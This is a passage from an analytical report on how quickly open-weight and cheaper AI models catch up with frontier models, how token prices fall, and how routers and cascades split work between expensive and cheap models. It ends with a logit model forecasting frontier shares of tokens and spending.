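All these lags start when a developer offers a model to the public, but the capability exists earlier. Epoch dates OpenAI's o3 to December 20, 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and dates the version customers could use to April 16, 2025. Adding those 117 days to a four-month open-weight lag would roughly double it.

Developers sometimes publish a model's results before outsiders can test the model. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Outsiders could check the proofs but couldn't run the model through a capability index. Epoch's data also include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind with no score. These systems add little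 to deployed capability unless their developers use them heavily, but they mean that the true frontier is further ahead than the public lag suggests.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a restricted release. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, describes it as the first model able to build sophisticated cyber exploits from start to finish without help. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. By late September the Chinese developer Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. The paper does not claim that the two models are equal, so the five-month gap is best read as the time until a comparable model was available.

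In June, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued that open-weight models had advanced so far that restricting Mythos no longer mattered. That was premature, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The restriction gave defenders a head start of some months, although that head start could not have lasted much longer.

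A restricted release also does little to limit access to a capability if a rival sells something similar. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and AISI counted both among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

| From | To | Estimated lag | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Public release | 0 to 4 months | A few cases |
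| Restricted release | Comparable open-weight model | About 5 months | One case, cyber only |
| Public frontier model | Open-weight model | 4 to 6 months on average | Good for benchmarks |
| Public frontier model | Home computer with a gaming card | 6 to 12 months | Fair, but from 2025 |
| Public frontier model | Phone | About 2 years | One coding test |

The last three rows all start from the public frontier, so adding them together would count the same months more than once.

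### How quickly prices fall

A matching model may still be expensive to run, so a forecaster also needs to know how fast the price of a given capability falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell at least tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, with large differences between tasks. Zhang and colleagues' quality-adjusted price decline of 71% a year is equivalent to a fall of about 3.4-fold.

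If prices fall 3.4-fold a year, a task that costs $10 today would cost $1 in 22 months. If they fall tenfold a year, it would take 12 months. Customers can sometimes pay less sooner by switching to an open-weight model. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks five months after Opus came out. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. GLM-5.2 saved much less, costing $6.12 against $15.17 for Opus 4.6. However, tasks that both models always solve are the easy ones, and on the long network attack V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model seven months older than V4-Pro.

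The prices of the most expensive models seem to follow a different pattern. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, published in March 2026, sorts 60 price observations into three tiers and fits a steady percentage decline to each:

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Observations | Estimated time for price to halve | Variation explained by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 23 | 1.10 years | 19% |
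| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 25 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 12 | 3.59 years | 3% |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* concludes that economy model prices follow a law of rapid decline while flagship prices do not, but its method can't support so sharp a contrast. There are only 12 flagship observations and the fit is poor, so the 95% interval for the annual change in flagship prices runs from roughly a 77% rise to a 61% fall. Economy prices fell by about 47% a year, which is well inside that range.

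Defining tiers by price also removes the largest price cuts from the flagship tier's record, because a flagship whose price drops below $5 leaves the tier. The paper also applies its price bands inconsistently. It lists GPT-4 as a flagship but uses GPT-4's launch price of $30 as the start of the mid tier's decline, which makes that decline look steeper.

Most importantly, the capability within each tier changes over time, so a flagship model in 2026 may cost as much as one did in 2024 but do far more. The same paper estimates that the cost of equivalent quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold a year, although its quality score is rough. Both findings can be true because any particular capability gets cheap quickly, while developers keep launching new models at high prices. An expensive tier can therefore last even though no model stays in it for long. In early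 2025, for example, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, about 30 times its price for GPT-4o.

### Why followers catch up

Followers catch up partly because training gets more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model in about 15 months through these efficiency gains alone.

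Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why better compute efficiency doesn't necessarily close the gap between leading developers and others. Better efficiency has an access effect, since more developers can afford to build a model of a given capability, and a performance effect, since everyone can build a better model with the computing power they already have. The developers with the most computing power benefit from both. They reach new capabilities first, and others follow once efficiency has improved enough.

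Data from the years since support the access effect. Epoch's data allow two comparisons between a closed model and a later open-weight one with a similar score:

| Closed model | Open-weight model | ECI scores | Ratio of training compute | Time predicted from efficiency | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 142.0 and 142.2 | 8 to 1 | 14 months | 3 months |
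| GPT-5 | Kimi K2.5 | 150.0 and 148.2 | 11 to 1 | 16 months | 6 months |

Both open-weight models caught up much faster than average efficiency gains would lead us to expect. Some of this speed may not be real, because Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative and tuning may have raised the followers' scores. The closed models may also have used more compute than they needed. But a difference of ten months or more suggests that followers also learn directly from the leaders.

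Followers can catch up through distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions and train their own models to produce similar answers. They get some of the results of the leader's research without repeating the experiments. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer that delays or restricts a release also delays followers from catching up this way.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (The Next Web, September 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, November 2026) quotes an American official who calls distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters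 that it was one factor among several. If the official is right, blocking distillation could lengthen the open-weight lag from about five months towards the 14 to 16 months expected from efficiency alone. Blocking it would change the lag much less if followers rely more on published research and their own ideas.

The evidence for the performance effect is mixed. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advanced by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Leading developers have also spent far more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But the average gap between open and closed models grew only from 7 points to 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the later figure, so efficiency has so far improved models across the field more than it has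 widened the gap between them.

Another assumption in the argument is that computing power is the main source of a leader's advantage. That assumption was natural in 2023, but it fits less well with Kaplan's account, in which algorithms have driven most recent gains. A lead based on secret methods can disappear quickly once the methods leak.

### What slows the spread

Developers know that their methods can leak. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy lengthens the lag, although nobody has measured by how much.

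Shortages of computing power mainly slow the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and in November Epoch found that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. Companies that host open-weight models need chips as much as closed developers do, so a shortage can keep a large open-weight model expensive long after its release. A closed developer could also hold back its largest model because it lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants to use it.

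Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters, citing safety. ChinaTechNews's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told reporters they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly given this reason before. If other Chinese developers do the same, the most capable models will take longer to become available as open weights, even if the developers' skills keep pace.

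Governments can also change who has access, sometimes in ways they don't intend. The US export-control order of June 2026 kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after Fable 5 came out, but customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 156 of those days. Unless the order also slowed Fable 5's rivals, it shortened the frontier's effective lead. The White House's voluntary framework could have a similar effect if its reviews delay closed models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

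China's draft export controls could lengthen the lag, because Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies and the deployment of restricted models abroad. It does not cover technology that is already public or access through websites or programming interfaces, and it would offer simpler licensing for open-source exports. The draft would not affect models that can already be downloaded, but it would add some delay to new ones. A stricter final version could stop Chinese developers from publishing their best models.

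U.S. restrictions might also cut American buyers off from Chinese open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called the adoption of these models a security risk and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, as The Record (November 2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. By Raschka's figures, on December 3 the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier and the best American one was 177. A bar would therefore roughly double the open-weight lag for the companies it covers, from three months to six, until American developers improved their models.

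### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Customers choose between models by what they can do, which a time lag doesn't measure directly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic had just released Fable 5, which scored 60. A much better frontier model widens the capability gap immediately, but the lag changes only as time passes.

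The same thing happens gradually when the frontier speeds up. A four-month lag is a gap of 2.7 points if the frontier gains 8 ECI points a year, and 5 points if it gains 15. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as suggesting that the pace of progress has since roughly doubled again, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. If that pace applied to the whole frontier, a four-month lag would be a gap of about 10 points.

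METR's time horizons show the effect in more familiar units. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR found that frontier horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If the doubling time is d months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/d):

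| Lag | Gap with a 7-month doubling time | Gap with a 3.6-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

The best public models now reach task lengths of about 27 hours. A model six months behind would reach 8.5 hours, a difference of 18.5 hours. If both kept doubling every 3.6 months, the ratio would stay at 3.2, but the difference would grow to 37 hours after one doubling and 74 after two. Knowing that the cheaper model was still six months behind would not help a customer with a 40-hour job.

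The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A 10% change would put the six-month gap between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. The horizons themselves are much less certain and could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

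However, equal ratios between time horizons are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI models than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A tenfold gap is a real difference in ability between models with time horizons of hours, but it may mean little between two weak models.

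Benchmark horizons also exaggerate what models do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If customers' work resembles this internal work, a six-month lag makes less than a 3.2-fold difference in the length of tasks that models can complete for them.

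The two-model market shows how much the pace could matter for the forecast. Zhang and colleagues' lead of 0.39 standard deviations is about four and a half months of progress at the rate they measured, which agrees well with Epoch's lag. Suppose the lag stays the same but the frontier moves twice as fast, so the lead doubles to 0.78. With the better model still costing ten times as much, its share of tokens changes as follows:

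| Price coefficient | Share with a lead of 0.39 | Share with a lead of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 37% | 63% |
| 1.07 | 24% | 53% |
| 1.87 | 7% | 31% |

In two of the three rows, the frontier gains a majority of tokens even though the cheaper model is no further behind in months, so a forecast based only on the lag would miss the shift. The shift would be smaller if customers ran out of work that needs the extra capability, or if frontier prices rose along with the lead.

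## Accounting for work split between expensive and cheap models

In the two-model market, each request goes to one model or the other. But a customer can also try the cheap model first and pay for the better one only when the cheap one fails, or use both for different parts of a job. Routers, software that assigns each request to a model, can lower the frontier's share of tokens even if customers value capability as much as before. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much work customers can split this way and how much they save.

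### Why one developer sells several grades

Splitting work is easy partly because frontier developers also sell cheap models. This table lists prices per million input and output tokens from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's price list, and, for Luna, a slightly older OpenAI list.

| OpenAI model | Price | Anthropic model | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 |
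| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 |

Both companies charge 80 times as much for the top model as for the bottom one. OpenAI's gap was much smaller before July 2026, when it cut Luna's price by 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Terra's price by only 20% at the same time and left the price of Sol, then its most powerful model, unchanged. Sol went from 5 times Luna's price to 25 times. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists a later promotion that brought the ratio between their input prices down to 20. Axios links the cuts to competition from cheap Chinese models, which would explain why OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model the most.

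One reason to sell several grades is to charge customers according to what they will pay, as in Mussa and Rosen's model. Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996) showed that manufacturers may even make some of their output worse on purpose. The University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017) describes their best-known case, a cheap IBM laser printer from 1990. It was identical to the expensive one except for a few extra chips that slowed it down.

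Suppose ten professionals would each pay $100 for a full product and $50 for a limited version, while ten hobbyists would each pay $40 and $35. Neither version costs anything to make. A seller offering only the full product earns the most, $1,000, by charging $100 and selling only to the professionals. If it adds the limited version at $35, it has to lower the full price to $85 to keep the professionals from switching, but its revenue rises to $1,200. The professionals save $15 each and the hobbyists are no worse off, so adding a limited version can benefit the seller and some buyers without hurting the others.

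This works because the limited version keeps most of its value for the hobbyists but only half for the professionals. If it were worth half as much as the full product to both groups, the seller could charge only $20 for it and $70 for the full product, and would earn $900. McAfee (2007) proves in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that when both versions cost the same to make, adding a version that is worth the same fraction of the full product's value to every customer never raises the seller's profit.

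Cheap AI models fit the profitable case if they answer simple questions almost as well as frontier models but often fail at hard ones. But smaller models also cost less to run, so they aren't purely damaged goods. Outsiders can't tell how much of the 80-fold price gap comes from the difference in running costs.

Developers also sell the same model at different speeds. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* has a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. OpenAI takes 40% off its standard rate for Astra for customers who can wait up to eight hours, and charges three times the standard rate for Ultrafast service. In March 2027, the Ultrafast rate will rise to six times the standard rate, or ten times the discounted rate, per token.

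Scarce computing power is a good reason for such prices, since discounts can move work to hours when chips would otherwise be idle. But a seller might delay cheap orders only to protect sales of the expensive service. McAfee tested this in 2006 by sending next-day and second-day FedEx packages to four addresses. Three of the four second-day packages sat in Los Angeles for a day and then travelled as quickly as the next-day ones. A customer could test OpenAI's background service similarly by recording when requests finish. If they always took nearly eight hours, even at quiet times, idle chips would be a poor explanation for the discount.

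Customers can also choose how much text a model generates to reason through a problem. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that, on coding tasks a model solved at every effort setting, each step up in effort raised the average cost without improving success. This held for all five models tested. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the theoretical point that customers get the full benefit of an expensive reasoning mode only if they can use it on the tasks where the fast mode makes large errors.

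### How routers and cascades work

A router can automate that aim. A full system works in four steps:

1. The router predicts how well each model would handle the request, using past results or people's preferences between answers.
2. It sends the request to the cheapest model that it expects to succeed.
3. A check examines the answer, for instance by running software tests or asking another model to grade it.
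4. If the answer fails the check, the router sends the request to a more expensive model.

Many routers stop after step 2. A cascade relies on steps 3 and 4, trying models in order of price until an answer passes.

Two early systems set the pattern for splitting work between models. FrugalGPT, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, learns a cascade, which *The Price of Thinking* (2026) describes as sending each request to increasingly expensive models until an answer is good enough. RouteLLM, by Ong and colleagues, trains a router on preference data to choose between a weaker and a stronger model.

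Developers sometimes route requests to a different model for safety rather than to save money. In most Claude applications, Anthropic's safeguards send Fable 5.2 queries flagged for cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and those flagged for biology to Opus 5. A customer who chose the frontier model may therefore get an answer from an older one.

### A worked cascade

Suppose a cheap model costs 1 per task and succeeds on 80% of tasks, while a frontier model costs 20 and always succeeds. A check catches three quarters of the cheap model's failures and never rejects a correct answer. For 100 tasks:

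- The cheap model tries all 100, at a cost of 100, and fails on 20.
- The check catches 15 failures, and the frontier model redoes those tasks at a cost of 300.
- The other 5 failures get through.

The average cost is 4 per task, and 5% of tasks end wrong. The frontier model handles 15% of the tasks but receives 75% of the spending. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error:

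| Strategy | Cost per task | Tasks that end wrong | Best choice when an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 1 | 20% | less than 20 |
| Cascade | 4 | 5% | 20 to 320 |
| Frontier model only | 20 | 0% | more than 320 |

The cascade is the best choice only if an error costs less than the saving per task divided by the 5% error rate. If the cheap model cost 10 cents a task and the frontier model $2, the cascade would save $1.60 a task and be the best choice for errors costing between $2 and $32. That range covers a badly sorted email but not a wrong figure in a contract.

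The result also depends on the accuracy and cost of the check. If the check also rejected a quarter of the correct answers, the frontier model would handle 35% of tasks and the average cost would double to 8. If each check also cost 2, the average would rise to 10, and the cascade would beat using the frontier model alone only if an error cost less than 200. Cascades are therefore better suited to work such as programming, where tests can check many answers cheaply, than to work such as legal advice, where checking an answer may take as much skill as writing it.

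### How well routers do in tests

Tests show smaller savings than the example when customers won't accept more errors. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers that chose among 13 leading models on 10 sets of questions. The best router cost up to 31.7% less than GPT-5, the strongest single model, at equal accuracy, and the best accuracy gain was about 4%. Several routers did no better than GPT-5 alone, and FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% worse than GPT-5, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because it chose from a different set of models.

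Savings can be much larger if customers accept slightly worse answers. *LLMRank* (2025) reports quality only 1.8% below that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 at nearly a twelfth of the cost. But that version was old and expensive, so it was easy to undercut.

Routers do worst on the requests where a good choice matters most. Li and colleagues ran a separate test with 20 small models. On questions that at most three of the models answered correctly, two of the better routers chose a correct model less than a quarter of the time. Most of the routers' gains seemed to come from recognising broad subjects, such as mathematics or code, rather than judging individual questions. If so, a company could get much of the benefit by setting a different default model for each department.

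Another problem is that most tests judge routers by benchmark scores. *RouteJudge* (2026) points out that the model with the best score may not be the one users prefer once they consider cost and speed.

### What companies did as bills rose

In July 2026 O'Brien, of the Associated Press, reported that some clients of the consultancy Bain had seen their token costs double "almost every other month". Bain's Jue Wang gave the example of paying $200 a month for each of 20,000 developers, or $4 million a month. Wang said that many companies used Anthropic's Opus for everything, "including generating emails", and were now looking for tools to send easy requests to cheaper models.

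Demand for routing has attracted investment. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, Axios, August 2026) reports that the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter for more than $8 billion and that Meta was reportedly building a rival. Mills argues that routing makes models interchangeable and could threaten frontier developers' margins. Matan Grinberg, chief executive of the routing company Factory AI, replies that routing also brings those developers more users and more work.

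In the cascade example, a customer that switches from the frontier model to the cascade cuts its payments to the frontier developer from 20 per task to 3. It would have to run 6.7 times as many tasks for the developer's revenue to recover. However, a customer that had been using only the cheap model would start paying the frontier developer 3 per task, so the effect on revenue depends on which customers adopt routing.

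Companies that sell routers claim large savings. Pan (潘), in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, a Chinese article that draws on reporting by The Information, collects several of these claims:

- Palantir says its tool cut computing costs by 97% in one case, by moving a task from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. This says little about the saving on a company's whole bill.
- McCarthy Building, a construction company that uses Palantir's tool, says it used 60% fewer tokens than in the same quarter a year earlier. The tool also rewrites prompts and blocks duplicate requests, so routing may not have caused most of the fall.
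- Cognition, which makes a coding application, says its router matched Fable 5's score on a coding benchmark at 35% lower cost. This is the most useful of the three claims because it holds measured quality constant, and it is close to the best result in Li and colleagues' tests.

Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the router company Martian, warns that sophisticated routers may do worse in practice than on benchmarks, and that it is hard to pick the best model from a user's first prompt. His warning is somewhat more credible because it goes against his commercial interest. Pan also reports that OpenRouter's automatic router chose Google's cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 10%, although customers can shift that balance towards cost or quality.

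### Cost per finished job

Critics of this approach argue that customers should compare the cost of finished jobs, not the price of tokens. A cheap model may need more text, more attempts and more human help. *Reasoning-Model Arbitrage* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, notes that company dashboards usually add up tokens by call, which hides the retries behind each resolved request. Failures that reach support staff don't appear in the AI bill. A service with a million requests a day and a 5% failure rate would have 50,000 failures a day.

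The post has no measurements, but Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who wrote the FrugalGPT paper, later helped measure part of the problem. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the listed prices of eight reasoning models with what they cost to run on nine sets of tasks. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was listed at 78% less than GPT-5.2, but its total bill was $643, compared with $527 for GPT-5.2.

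The main cause was thinking tokens, the text a model generates while reasoning. On one mathematics problem that both models answered correctly, Gemini generated 11,749 thinking tokens and GPT-5.2 generated 461. When Chen and colleagues left out the cost of thinking tokens, 70% of the reversals disappeared. *The Price of Thinking* reports that a later version of their study found reversals in about one in three of 336 comparisons.

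Even so, in most comparisons the model with the lower listed price also cost less to run. The study measured cost separately from accuracy, so a more expensive run could still have been better value. The largest reversal, 28-fold, seems to compare a model that used extended thinking with one that did not. The paper's example among models that all used it is a 6.2-fold difference.

Open-weight models may need a larger correction than closed ones. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models for the same work. If that still held, the roughly tenfold gap in average token prices on OpenRouter would shrink to a 2.5- to 6.7-fold gap in cost per task, though the models tested are now old.

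Expensive models can be better value even when mistakes cost little. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that on hard mathematics questions, reasoning models gave better value than other models once a mistake cost more than $0.20. Reasoning models are slow, so this threshold rose when waiting also had a cost. It was about $10 if a minute's wait cost up to $5, and $100 if a minute's wait cost $10.

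A high price does not guarantee good work, though. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests how well models plan changes to a company and scores the value of their decisions. OpenAI's Astra scored 6.8% at $14.00 per run, while Sol scored 6.5% at $2.47. Anthropic's Fable was the most expensive model, at $14.37, but came fourth. Gemini Flash cost about as much as Sol and added almost no value. A company would have to test models on its own work to find differences like these.

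Long agent tasks are harder to split because the discount on resent text applies only if the same model has already processed it. Suppose an agent using Astra has built up 100,000 tokens of stored text, and its next step needs 1,000 tokens of output. At OpenAI's prices, that step would cost $0.08 on Astra, with $0.04 for the stored text and $0.04 for the output. On Sol, the cheaper model, it would cost $0.21, with $0.20 for reading the same text for the first time and $0.01 for the output. If the agent stayed on Sol, the discount would apply from then on, and the switch would pay for itself after about four steps. Routers therefore save more when they assign whole jobs or long stretches of work than when they choose a model at every step.

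### Small models inside agents

A developer can avoid some of that cost by giving separate models small, self-contained parts of a job. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that most of what agents do is narrow and repetitive, such as filling in a form or calling another program. They define a small model as one that runs fast enough for one user on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 usually meant fewer than 10 billion parameters. They say that serving a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

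They also propose how to switch to small models. A company records its agent's requests, removes private data, and groups similar requests together. It then trains a small model for each group, and 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. Training on a single output format can also prevent errors that would crash the software that uses the model. Larger models would still handle open conversation and difficult reasoning.

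Belcak and colleagues address two main objections. The first is that large models understand language better, even in narrow tasks. They reply that extra training can make a small model reliable enough, and that agents break hard problems into simple parts anyway. The second reply assumes that something has already divided the problem correctly, which may itself take a frontier model. The other objection is that big providers can keep their chips busier, and so serve large models more cheaply than a company can run its own small ones. Belcak and colleagues concede that this question is still open.

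Prices since then have strengthened the objection about big providers. Luna or Haiku, at $0.10 per million input tokens, can process the 86,200 tokens of an average agent request on OpenRouter for less than a cent. A company therefore saves little by running its own model unless it has a huge number of requests, though it may still do so to keep its data private. The work that Belcak and colleagues describe may well go to cheap models, but those models could belong to the frontier developers.

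The paper comes from the chipmaker Nvidia, although it states that the views are the authors' own, and it cites Nvidia's small models and serving software as evidence. Nvidia sells both the graphics cards on which people run small models and the data-centre chips that serve the largest ones, so its commercial interest doesn't clearly favour either. A bigger weakness is that much of the evidence is benchmark scores, which don't show how often a small model would finish a real agent's job.

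### Adjusting the forecast

Gateway figures already count tokens under the model that processed them, so the starting shares include any routing that customers do today. A forecaster should adjust only for growth in routing, and should include customers who move to more expensive models as well as those who move to cheaper ones.

In the earlier two-model market with a price coefficient of 0.69, the better model costs ten times as much and has 37% of tokens. Suppose 40% of each model's work moves to a cascade with the success rates in the worked example, and every attempt at a task uses the same number of tokens. The cheap model then completes 85% of the work moved from the frontier model, while 15% of the work moved from the cheap model goes on to the frontier model. The better model's share of tokens falls to about 27%, but it still has 78% of spending. If only frontier customers adopted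 the cascade, the better model would have 24% of tokens and 76% of spending.

Cascades therefore favour the mixed outcome. Every task starts with the cheap model, so the frontier model can't make more than half of the attempts. But the frontier model accounts for most of the spending whenever the share of tasks it redoes exceeds the ratio of the cheap model's price to the frontier model's, which is 5% in the worked example. The cheap model's success rate would have to rise from 80% to above 93% before the frontier model lost its majority of spending. At the 80-to-1 price ratio in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current ranges, it would have to exceed 98%.

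## Combining the estimates into a forecast

A simple model needs four numbers. The capability coefficient θ and the price coefficient λ describe how strongly customers respond to quality and price. The other two describe the market: the frontier model's lead in capability, g, measured in standard deviations, and the ratio of its price to a cheaper follower's, r. If the two models are otherwise identical, the logit equation gives:

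frontier tokens / follower tokens = e^(θg) × r^(−λ)

Multiplying the result by r gives the ratio of spending. If a ratio is R, the frontier model's share is R / (1 + R).

### Four cases

The values below are illustrative. The price ratio is 20 throughout, which is the current ratio between OpenAI's Sol and Luna.

| Case | θ | Lead | λ | Frontier's share of tokens | Frontier's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
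| Demanding work | 3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 36% | 92% |
| Undemanding work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 14% | 76% |
| Demanding work, wider lead | 3 | 1 | 0.69 | 72% | 98% |
| Demanding work, price-sensitive customers | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5% | 50% |

In the top row, e^1.5 is 4.48 and 20^(−0.69) is 0.127, so the frontier model processes 0.57 tokens for each token the follower processes, or 36% of the total. Because its price is 20 times the follower's, it receives $11.30 for each dollar spent on the follower, or 92% of spending.

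The bottom row differs only in λ, yet the frontier's share of tokens falls from 36% to 5% and it no longer receives most of the spending. Published estimates of λ run from 0.69 to about 2, so the data allow a difference this large. A forecast that uses one value of λ and varies everything else will look far more certain than it should.

The ratio of frontier to follower spending is e^(θg) × r^(1−λ), where r is the ratio of their prices. If λ is below 1, this spending ratio rises as the frontier model becomes relatively more expensive, which is strange. At λ = 0.69, doubling the frontier model's price would raise its revenue relative to the follower's by 24%. The frontier model would also get most of the spending whenever it has any lead and costs more, so a forecaster who uses 0.69 has ruled out the tiered outcome before looking at the market.

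### Conditions for each outcome

Taking logarithms turns the model into a rule for each outcome:

- The market is concentrated if θg is greater than λ ln r.
- It is tiered if θg is less than (λ − 1) ln r.
- It is mixed, with most spending but a minority of tokens at the frontier, if θg lies between the two.

The distance between the two thresholds is ln r for any value of λ. It is 2.3 when the frontier model costs ten times as much as its follower and 0.7 when it costs twice as much. The mixed outcome is therefore hard to avoid while the best models cost many times more than their followers.

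OpenRouter's shares help to narrow down λ. In late November, closed models there had 22% of tokens at about ten times the price of open-weight models. If we treat closed models as the frontier and use last spring's lead of 0.39, fitting both those shares and the relationship between the two coefficients in Zhang and colleagues' estimates requires a λ of about 1.1 and a θ of about 3.4. The fit is rough because many closed models are far from the frontier. But Demirer and colleagues found a similar number when they compared companies that host the same model, with customers' short-run response to price just above one. Changing hosts is easier than changing models, so customers probably respond less than this to a price gap between models in the short run, though they may respond more given time.

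With a λ of 1.1, a θ of 3.4 and a tenfold price ratio, the frontier needs a lead of about 0.75 standard deviations to win most of the tokens. That is nearly nine months of progress at the pace Zhang and colleagues measured, or a little over four months if the frontier moves twice as fast. The frontier keeps most of the spending unless its lead falls below 0.07 standard deviations, which is less than a month of progress. With a λ of 1.87 and a θ of 4.5, the market is tiered at any lead below 0.45 standard deviations.

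### Adding up different kinds of work

Customers' needs vary, so the next step is to apply the formula to each kind of work and add up the results. This example uses a λ of 1.1, a lead of 0.4 and a price ratio of 10:

| Kind of work | Share of all tokens | θ | Frontier's share of its tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long coding and agent jobs | 50% | 4 | 28% |
| General office work | 35% | 3 | 21% |
| Simple requests | 15% | 1 | 11% |

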